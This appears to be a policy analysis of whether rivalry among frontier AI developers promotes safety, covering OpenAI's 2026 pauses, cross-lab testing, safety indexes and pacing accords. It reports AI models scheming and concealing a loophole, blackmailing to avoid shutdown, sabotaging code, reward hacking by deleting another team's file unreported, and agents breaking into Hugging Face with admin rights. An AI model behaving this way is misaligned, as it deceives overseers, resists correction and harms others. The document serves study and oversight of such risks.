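On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of its other work with Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

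As part of the new precautions, automated systems now monitor OpenAI's models during training and tests, using about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. After a serious alarm, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring. A company that cared only about speed would not have accepted these burdens, particularly when its closest rival had said days earlier that it had no need to slow down.

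The pause set OpenAI back very little, though. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 ECI points a year, stopping all progress for two weeks would mean losing about half a point, which is well within the index's margin of error. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and it immediately took first place. So OpenAI did not have to choose between safety and its competitive position, and may have known this in advance.

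OpenAI gave the July attack, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research as its reasons for the pause. It did not mention competitors. Its policy already required extra safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the pause partly followed from a rule it had written more than a year earlier.

Competition for staff may still have encouraged caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it hadn't paused. Its head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left. If researchers can easily move to a similar company, a developer that wants to keep them has reason to be careful. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have encouraged either caution or speed, since investors dislike both scandals and delays.

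The second pause was a harder test, because OpenAI lost its sole lead during it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which tied with Astra on the ECI, but OpenAI continued the pause for more than a week. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went to partners on 30 September, and OpenAI resumed the next day. The timing could be a coincidence, because OpenAI may have just finished its repairs.

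These pauses show that a developer with close rivals can sometimes stop alone. Competition may still have shortened them, since nobody knows how long OpenAI would have waited without rivals. Both were also short enough that OpenAI could expect to catch up when it released its next model. A six-month pause would have been much harder to recover from in a year when new models took the lead every few weeks. Freedman expects the length of such pauses to depend partly on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its own models are safe.

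## Whether rivals can check each other's safety

A company that struggles to verify its own models could let a rival test them. The mutual-restraint argument requires close rivals to be able to find each other's failings, want to expose them, and change each other's conduct by doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can find failings in each other's released models. It is much less clear that they want to keep looking, or that either has changed its conduct as a result.

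### What a rival can and can't see

A developer of similar ability can run its own alignment tests on a rival's model. These tests check whether a model behaves as people intend when it has a chance to lie, cheat or help a criminal. As with private benchmarks, the rival can't have trained its model on tests it has never seen.

The developer's engineers can also recognise a weak safety report. Suppose Birch reports that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests. An Alder engineer might ask whether Birch also tried disguising the requests, because Alder's own model did just as well until someone translated the requests into another language. If one of Birch's customers complains that the model deleted files and lied about it, Alder can recreate the situation a hundred times to see whether the failure was a fluke. It can then run the same test on its own model.

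Most of what a rival can't see happens before release. Tests on a finished model may reveal harmful behavior, but they don't show what in the training caused it. A rival also can't test unreleased models or watch how the other company's staff use them. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that companies have often run models internally without safeguards (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased, so a rival's tests of OpenAI's public models would not have covered them.

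### The joint evaluation of August 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published the results together on 27 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. It was the first major exercise of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

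All of these models were already public. OpenAI (2025) sent its tests to Claude through Anthropic's public API, a connection that lets software use a model directly. Each company relaxed some filters around its models that would otherwise have blocked the tests. OpenAI ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

| OpenAI's test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password protection | Keep a password in its instructions secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
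| Conflicting instructions | Obey its original instructions when a user pushes against them | Both Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
| StrongREJECT | Refuse 60 harmful requests, each disguised in about 20 ways | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude |
| Maths tutor | Guide a student without giving away the answer | o3 and Sonnet 4 (with reasoning off) did best |
| Factual questions | Answer from memory or admit uncertainty | Claude declined up to 70%, and OpenAI's models answered more but made more errors |
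| Scheming | Act honestly in 13 simulated jobs, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least |

Some of these tests are deliberately harsh. The StrongREJECT score counts only the most harmful tenth of a model's answers. If a model resisted 18 of the 20 versions of a request but gave fully harmful answers to the other two, it would score zero on that request.

On the factual questions, the models differed more in caution than in knowledge. On questions about music, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 81% and got a quarter of the rest right, or about 5% of the total. Opus 4 declined 62% and got half of the rest right, or 19% of the total. Across all topics, however, OpenAI's o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, though o3 guessed more often.

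In one scheming test, Opus 4 had a fixed allowance of computing power that was too small for its task, and it could use a loophole to get more. When later asked about this, in some runs it planned in its written reasoning to avoid admitting what it had done. OpenAI noted that o3 usually stated openly in its reasoning that it planned to lie, which made it easier to monitor. Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even when it was being deceptive.

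Anthropic tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, misuse and whistleblowing. Techzine (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious but often sycophantic, and they sometimes confirmed a user's delusions. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic and OpenAI both found that reasoning models resisted attempts to get around their safeguards better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

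### How a tester's own models shape its tests

The exercise also showed that a company's tests can be unfair to a rival's models, because the company builds them around its own. OpenAI's automated grader for StrongREJECT often failed responses that steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing bluntly. In one test, the user asked for a polite way for a landlord to turn away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained what the law requires. Claude models gave more answers that redirected the user in this way than OpenAI's models did. After reading many of them, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of o3's apparent lead.

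Other tests were probably unfair to OpenAI. Its testers found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking OpenAI's models, then used them on Claude, which may have weaknesses those prompts didn't reveal. OpenAI also left out its "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude doesn't have. With that layer, o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutor test and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, so the published comparison understated how well both models resist in normal use.

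The raw scores from a rival's tests can therefore be too high or too low, so someone has to read the models' answers before drawing conclusions. OpenAI read them and corrected a result that had favored its own models, which it would not have done if it had wanted only to embarrass Anthropic.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the tests ended. It said the model was less sycophantic and harder to misuse, two areas where Anthropic had found room for improvement. But OpenAI also said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and it credited the gains on misuse partly to a new training method, so GPT-5 might well have been just as safe without the exercise.

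Anthropic's clearest follow-up was the October 2025 release of Petri, a free program that automates the kind of testing it had used on OpenAI's models. It also published Petri's results for 14 models from several companies. Petri made such tests easier for others to run, but its release isn't evidence that OpenAI's findings made Claude safer.

The exercise was therefore useful mainly for what people learned from it. Each company got an outside check on its results and some unfamiliar test scenarios, and the public got both sets of findings. Nobody has shown that either company delayed a release or added a safeguard because of the findings.

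### Whether the practice spread

Companies continue to test rivals' public models on their own initiative. In its 2025 research on "agentic misalignment", for example, Anthropic put models from across the industry in situations where they could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes four more kinds of failure, including models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. One of the co-authors works at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

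Formal exchanges between companies have been harder to sustain. Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary of reporting by The Information. The agreement would have covered only models already on sale, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the companies drew up contracts but then dropped the plan for unknown reasons.

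In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed that rivals get a week or two to examine each new model before its release, and that the government step in only if a company ignored a problem its rivals found. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. They don't share unreleased models, and Musk's xAI isn't a member.

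Musk repeated the idea of cross-testing in September, when he compared the present system to marking your own homework. A partial transcript in 华尔街见闻 shows that he also worried about companies training their models to pass familiar tests. This is harder to do when several rivals each bring their own tests. Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

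Giving rivals access before release would improve on the 2025 exercise, because a company could still fix the problems they found. But a model can do damage long before its developer considers it ready to release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before Musk's plan would have given rivals access.

### Public criticism of xAI

A company can also criticise a rival without its cooperation. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report reckless, though he admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems of their own. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published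 the results.

On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card, a short report on the model's safety tests and safeguards. The criticism may have contributed, but xAI was also being criticized for antisemitic posts by Grok and had recently agreed to sign the safety chapter of a European code of practice.

The model card improved xAI's disclosure, but it doesn't show that xAI tested Grok 4 more thoroughly because of its critics, or that xAI would have delayed the model if a test had gone badly. The criticism also required little inside knowledge, since anyone could see that a report was missing. Barak and Marks added authority because they knew from their own work that a company could publish such a report without seriously harming its business.

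### Responses to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's rivals mostly treated the July 2026 attack as a problem for the whole industry. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that by early August Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Amodei later described Anthropic's incidents as similar but less severe, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

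Musk was harsher, saying that OpenAI had taken a week to notice what its agents were doing and that the agents had gained administrator rights on its servers. He added that Anthropic had reported incidents too, and he used the attack to argue for testing by rivals.

Many employees wanted something stronger. After the attack, people at several competing companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint letter. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. They would have less need for such guidance if they could already check each other reliably.

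Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that the three companies were working together on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said they had been in contact for weeks, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*.

Rivals' scrutiny did not prevent the attack or bring it to light. METR, which is not a competitor, carried out the outside investigation afterwards. OpenAI did not mention competitors when it explained its August pause. The incident's clearest effect on a rival was that Anthropic examined its own failures and published them. That is useful, but Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's disclosure and had not discovered anything about OpenAI itself.

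### Marketing and silence

A rival's criticism can be true even if it is also marketing, and others can check it if the rival publishes its method. Anthropic sells itself as a careful company, so it gains when OpenAI looks careless. But both companies have also published results that make their own products look bad. For example, Claude Opus 4 did worse than GPT-4.1 on Anthropic's blackmail test.

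Self-interest probably distorts which safety problems rivals talk about. Suppose a developer, Alder, finds that the model of its rival, Birch, helps people plan attacks. Alder has a strong incentive to say so, unless its own model has the same problem. Then it may prefer to keep quiet, because customers would ask about its model next and a scandal could bring strict rules for all developers. Close rivals use similar methods and tend to have similar faults, so they may stay silent about the most important ones.

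The companies' conduct gives this worry some support. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, says OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. OpenAI told Axios that it still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents but was working on one. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other's models, which would make it harder for smaller companies to compete and do little to improve safety.

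The more companies there are, the harder it is for all of them to stay quiet about safety problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to stay quiet, as would companies such as SpaceXAI, which has less to lose from strict rules on the most capable models if its own are behind. Staff also move between companies and take what they know with them. The 2025 exercise suggests that agreeing in advance to publish would also help. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to publishing together, neither could easily withhold an embarrassing result.

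### Legal and commercial obstacles

Rivals aren't dependable inspectors of each other's models, because a company can withdraw a rival's access whenever it likes, including over a commercial dispute unrelated to safety. In August 2025, the month the joint results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* says OpenAI programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. According to Techzine, both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the safety tests.

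Ehsan points out that access for testing would also make distillation possible. Musk replies that the tested company can audit its logs for suspicious use. This could work, because safety tests appear to need far fewer requests than large-scale distillation. OpenAI's StrongREJECT test needs about 1,200 requests and its scheming tests need 1,300 runs, although each run has many steps. The distillation that Anthropic alleged in February took more than 16 million exchanges. A limit on requests could therefore allow safety tests while preventing large-scale distillation.

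But a log can't stop a tester from learning where a model is weak. Alder might discover that Birch's model handles long tasks badly and design its next advertising campaign around that. This would hurt Birch immediately, while society as a whole shares the benefits of safer models.

Legal liability is another deterrent to letting rivals test a model. Musk said that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had warned that it was dangerous. That liability would give companies a strong reason to heed warnings, which the mutual-restraint argument depends on, but also a good reason never to invite them. Ehsan argues that legally requiring every developer to accept such tests would remove the advantage of refusing them.

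Competition law may be less of an obstacle to companies testing each other's models than it first appears. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that even a small chance of antitrust action could deter companies from testing models together, and recommends that the US government create clear exemptions. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic still ran the 2025 exercise together, and Lehane said in September 2026 that the companies didn't need an exemption to coordinate on safety. An agreement to slow development is harder to justify legally than testing a rival's public model, because it might raise prices and reduce output, while testing does neither.

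### Rivals and independent evaluators

Independent evaluators such as METR don't sell competing models, so developers can show them much more than they can show rivals. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that helped cause a catastrophe. Anthropic removed some text from the public version to protect commercial secrets and prevent misuse. METR saw all the removed text (Anthropic, 2025) and published its own review of the report. Anthropic would be very unlikely to show that text to OpenAI.

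| | Close rival | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Access to released models | As a customer or by agreement, but the developer can end it | The same, often with extra help |
| Access to unreleased models, training and internal use | None in the known exchanges | Some, if the developer allows it |
| Skill | Trains similar models and has seen their failures first-hand | Specialises in testing, but trains no frontier models of its own |
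| Interest in finding faults | Strong for faults that only the other company has | Depends on its reputation for accuracy |
| Interest in staying quiet | Strong for faults that both companies share | Needs the developer's goodwill to keep its access |

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are using independent evaluators more, but that people question both the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator that publishes a report damaging to a company may not be invited back. A rival depends less on the company's goodwill, since it can buy ordinary access to a public model and publish what it finds.

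Government bodies could be more independent of the companies, but Musk objects that officials who don't build frontier models can't easily judge whether one is ready for release. A week before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a compromise. The industry would pay for a standards body to test models before release, and the federal government would oversee it.

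Rivals and evaluators could also divide the work. Alder could give its private tests to METR, which would run them on Birch's unreleased models and report the failures. Birch would face tests it hadn't trained for, and Alder would never see Birch's models. Musk's suggestion that companies publish their safety tests would achieve some of this, but a developer could then train its models to pass the tests.

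### How much closeness matters

A company doesn't need an equally capable model to find faults in another company's model. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a specialist testing organisation, developed almost all of their scheming scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, yet the scenarios also revealed scheming in the larger and more capable Opus 4 and o3. METR tests frontier models without having one of its own. Meta or SpaceXAI could run useful tests on Claude even if their own models were less capable.

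A weaker developer would still miss more safety problems. Opus 4 and o3 both sometimes detected that they were being tested, and a model that detects this may behave better than usual. Less capable models are worse at marking the answers of more capable ones, and the errors in OpenAI's own marking suggest that this is already difficult between models of similar capability. A developer a year behind also won't have seen the failures that appear only in more capable models.

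Closeness in capability most strongly affects developers' motives. Alder benefits from exposing a fault in Birch's model only if Birch's customers would consider switching to Alder, which is more likely when the two companies' models are similarly capable. But closeness also gives Birch more reason to refuse access, because a developer at the same level can make the best use of whatever it learns. A developer further behind or a university is less of a threat, so Birch might let it see more.

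If one company moved far ahead of all the others, independent evaluators could still test its models, and weaker developers could publish any faults they found in them. But customers who learned of a fault would have no comparable product to switch to.

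## Competing to be the safer developer

Amodei calls developers' efforts to match or beat each other's safety work a "Race to the Top" and says the idea helped lead to Anthropic's founding.

### Amodei's argument

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes several ways one company's responsible practices can spread to others. Other developers can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices also attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices. He writes that after a few recruits tell the companies they rejected which practice drew them elsewhere, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

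But Amodei calls the practice only "X", and a company can be interested in something without doing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates cite X to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much X matters.

Amodei concedes that a leading company has more power to push others toward safer practices but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that the race to the top still works, though less strongly, for a company that isn't first. His argument is therefore a better reason for Anthropic to stay near the front than to lead. With three companies so close, it could probably fall a few weeks behind and keep most of its influence.

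### How three practices spread

| Practice | First of these developers | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta and xAI, February 2025 |
| Model report that covers dangerous abilities | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, July 2023; Google, December 2023; xAI, August 2025 |
| Rewards for getting past a model's safeguards against catastrophic misuse | Anthropic, August 2024 | OpenAI, July 2025; Meta, by June 2026 |

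Safety frameworks are the best-known example of developers competing on safety. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic published its own. No law required one at the time, but the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

Government pressure explains the later dates better than rivalry does. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish one by the next summit. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the month of that deadline. Mistral, a French developer, and Z.ai made the same promise, but neither had a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies.

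*Two Anthropics*, an essay aimed partly at investors, notes that the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind resemble Anthropic's, but that similar regulatory pressure could have produced similar documents. Anthropic's influence and regulatory pressure may both be part of the explanation, because Anthropic's framework gave governments an example of what to ask for. If so, the practice spread more through politics than through competition for recruits and customers. Amodei counts advocacy for public rules as part of Anthropic's strategy.

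OpenAI led on model reports, and Anthropic followed. Researchers, most of them at Google, had proposed short "model cards" in 2019. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was much longer and included tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published a comparable report on Claude 2 four months later. Ten days after that, seven companies promised the White House that they would report on major new models. The promise itself therefore can't explain Anthropic's report, although the White House had been talking to the companies since May.

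The same promise covered rewards for outsiders who find faults. OpenAI already had such a programme, but it excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous requests. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one such jailbreak in July 2025, when it released the first model it treated as highly capable in biology. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or it may have needed the testers by then anyway.

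The dates sometimes don't show which developer led. For example, METR published its outside review of OpenAI's safety experiments on open-weight models on 23 October 2025, and its review of Anthropic's sabotage report five days later.

Other practices have hardly spread, even among close rivals. Anthropic publishes both Claude's standing instructions and a detailed account of how Claude should behave. OpenAI publishes a similar account for its models but not their instructions, and xAI publishes some of its models' instructions. The other six companies in the Index, including Google DeepMind, publish neither. xAI started publishing instructions in May 2025, after someone altered Grok's and it began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, so that scandal explains xAI's decision better than Anthropic's example does.

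Retreats from safety commitments can also spread. The Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic did not start the trend, since OpenAI had added its clause about less careful rivals ten months before Anthropic's retreat.

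### Whether equally capable models are equally safe

If close rivals push one another to improve safety, similarly capable models should also be similarly safe. One way to check this is with the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often an AI agent "reward hacks", or cheats on an ordinary task.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over the scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would therefore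 score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario.

| Model | Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 or less | 50.9% |

These results appear to support the idea. The best models from the three leading companies are close on both measures, while Grok 4.7 is behind on capability and cheats in half its runs. The order among the three is less certain because the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

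But models from the same company can differ more than models from rival companies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September, cheated in 62.8% of runs, the worst result of any model, while its Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, near the top of the capability rankings in August, cheated in 14.1%. Google's improvement within about two months is the kind of change a race to the top should produce. Pressure from the tracker can't have caused it, though, because Gray Swan hadn't launched the tracker yet.

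The order also depends on the test. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus, though the gap between Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.6%, is small enough to be chance. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's own test of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads.

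Britain's safety institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, "not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Developers could therefore compete to reduce it. Customers would need outside tests to tell which developer had reduced it most, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

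Gray Swan keeps its test questions private and pays for its public tests itself. But it also sells private tests to developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's first place shouldn't carry much weight until someone without such ties repeats the test.

### Grades for the companies' conduct

Unlike Gray Swan, which measures the behavior of models, the AI Safety Index mostly grades the conduct of companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, whistleblowing and information sharing. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the areas they know best. They use fixed standards, so every company could get an A, but each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages the experts' grades for each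 area, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0, and then averages the areas.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 |

The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Seven of the eight companies in both editions have scored lower since then. For the top three, the change is too small to mean much, especially since the Institute added an expert to the panel and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. xAI's score fell further, which may be partly because it did not answer the Institute's survey.

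Over a longer period, OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have moved closer to Anthropic. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. But the companies below them have not made the same progress. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, already described a widening gap between the top performers and the rest.

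xAI is the clearest sign that closeness in capability doesn't bring closeness in safety conduct. It got a failing grade in July, and the next month its Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. Catching up with the leaders' models evidently did not require catching up with their safety work.

*Two Anthropics* suggests comparing how fast capability spreads with how fast safety practices do. Chinese developers are roughly four to nine months behind in capability, yet DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still had no published safety framework in June 2026, more than two and a half years after Anthropic published its own. The comparison is a little unfair to Chinese companies, which answer to binding rules and rarely make voluntary commitments. That reason doesn't apply to Mistral, a French company that also had no published framework.

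The Institute publishes the grades partly to create reputational pressure against commercial incentives, so the Index is an attempt to make developers compete on safety. The grades rely mainly on public information, and the Institute can't verify what companies report. A developer that tested thoroughly but said little would get a poor grade, and one that published a lot might get a better grade than its conduct deserved.

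### The case against Anthropic's strategy

On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

One of the signatories was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, whose Index ranks Anthropic first. The two judgements are compatible, because Anthropic came first with only a C+ and received a D+ for preparing for AI that people might lose control of. Critics can also have interests of their own. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals.

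Mowshowitz makes a similar objection. He argues that when Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, it induces other companies to compete on both capability and safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, getting every company to that standard sooner does little good while they all build more dangerous systems sooner.

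Amodei's essay gives Anthropic's general defence. He thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He also believes careful developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He says Anthropic's effect should be judged against a world in which it doesn't exist and less careful companies set the pace.

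That comparison depends on how much the practices Anthropic spreads reduce the chance of catastrophe and how much the extra competition raises it. Nobody has measured either effect. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without Anthropic would be 20%. If the practices it spreads cut that chance by a quarter, it falls to 15%. But if the extra competition also leaves less time for safety research and raises the chance by a third, it returns to 20%, and Anthropic has made no net difference to the risk. The tracker and the Index provide evidence only about the first effect.

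### Telling a race to the top from advertising

Safety claims can be useful advertising even when they are true. One of the Index's reviewers used the term "safety-washing" for companies that present their products as safer than the alternatives when the products barely differ on the largest risks.

One way to tell the difference is to look at what a company gives up. Suppose Alder holds back a model for two months because it fails a safety test, and explains why. If Birch later holds back its own model for failing the same test, with no law requiring it to, Alder's care has spread. If Birch instead publishes a long report about the test and releases the model on schedule, only the paperwork has spread. Frameworks, reports and small rewards for finding jailbreaks require little from a large company, and these practices have spread most clearly. A company that keeps a pledge to pause can lose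 its lead, and four of the leading companies have weakened their pledges.

Anthropic has sometimes lost business because of its principles. In early 2026 it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost the contract, and the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk" until a judge temporarily intervened in March. Meanwhile, xAI was offering the military its models "without ideological constraints". Anthropic's refusal is hard to dismiss as advertising, but it also shows that a powerful customer can punish a developer for restraint.

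Outside tests could provide better evidence over the next year, because a developer can't lower its cheating rate through publicity. If business customers start asking for Gray Swan's results, SpaceXAI will have a commercial reason to reduce Grok's cheating rate, and a sharp fall from 50.9% would suggest that reputation can change a model's behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if SpaceXAI delayed a release to achieve that fall.

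## Agreements among rivals to slow down

In autumn 2026, the leading American developers began looking for rules that would cover all of them. Several leaders called for pacing, which means slowing capability gains enough for safety work to keep up. By early December, their companies had agreed on auditors and board committees, but not on a limit on how fast their models could improve.

### Amodei's three steps

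Amodei set out the first detailed plan on 12 September. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside assessors continuing access similar to an employee's.
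2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan bound only Anthropic, which committed itself to embedded evaluators straight away. Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

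Other heads of American developers also backed a slower pace that month, but supporting the general idea required little of them. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body to test models before release, and Musk wanted rivals to do the testing. A company could accept either plan and still train its next model as fast as it liked. At the end of November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a limit on capability itself.

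### The White House accord and the Paris Call

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the same day he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

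Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then sets out four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
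2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. Suppose Alder's only control is an alarm that sounds when a model reaches the internet. An auditor could truthfully report that the alarm works, even if Alder lacks five other controls it needs.

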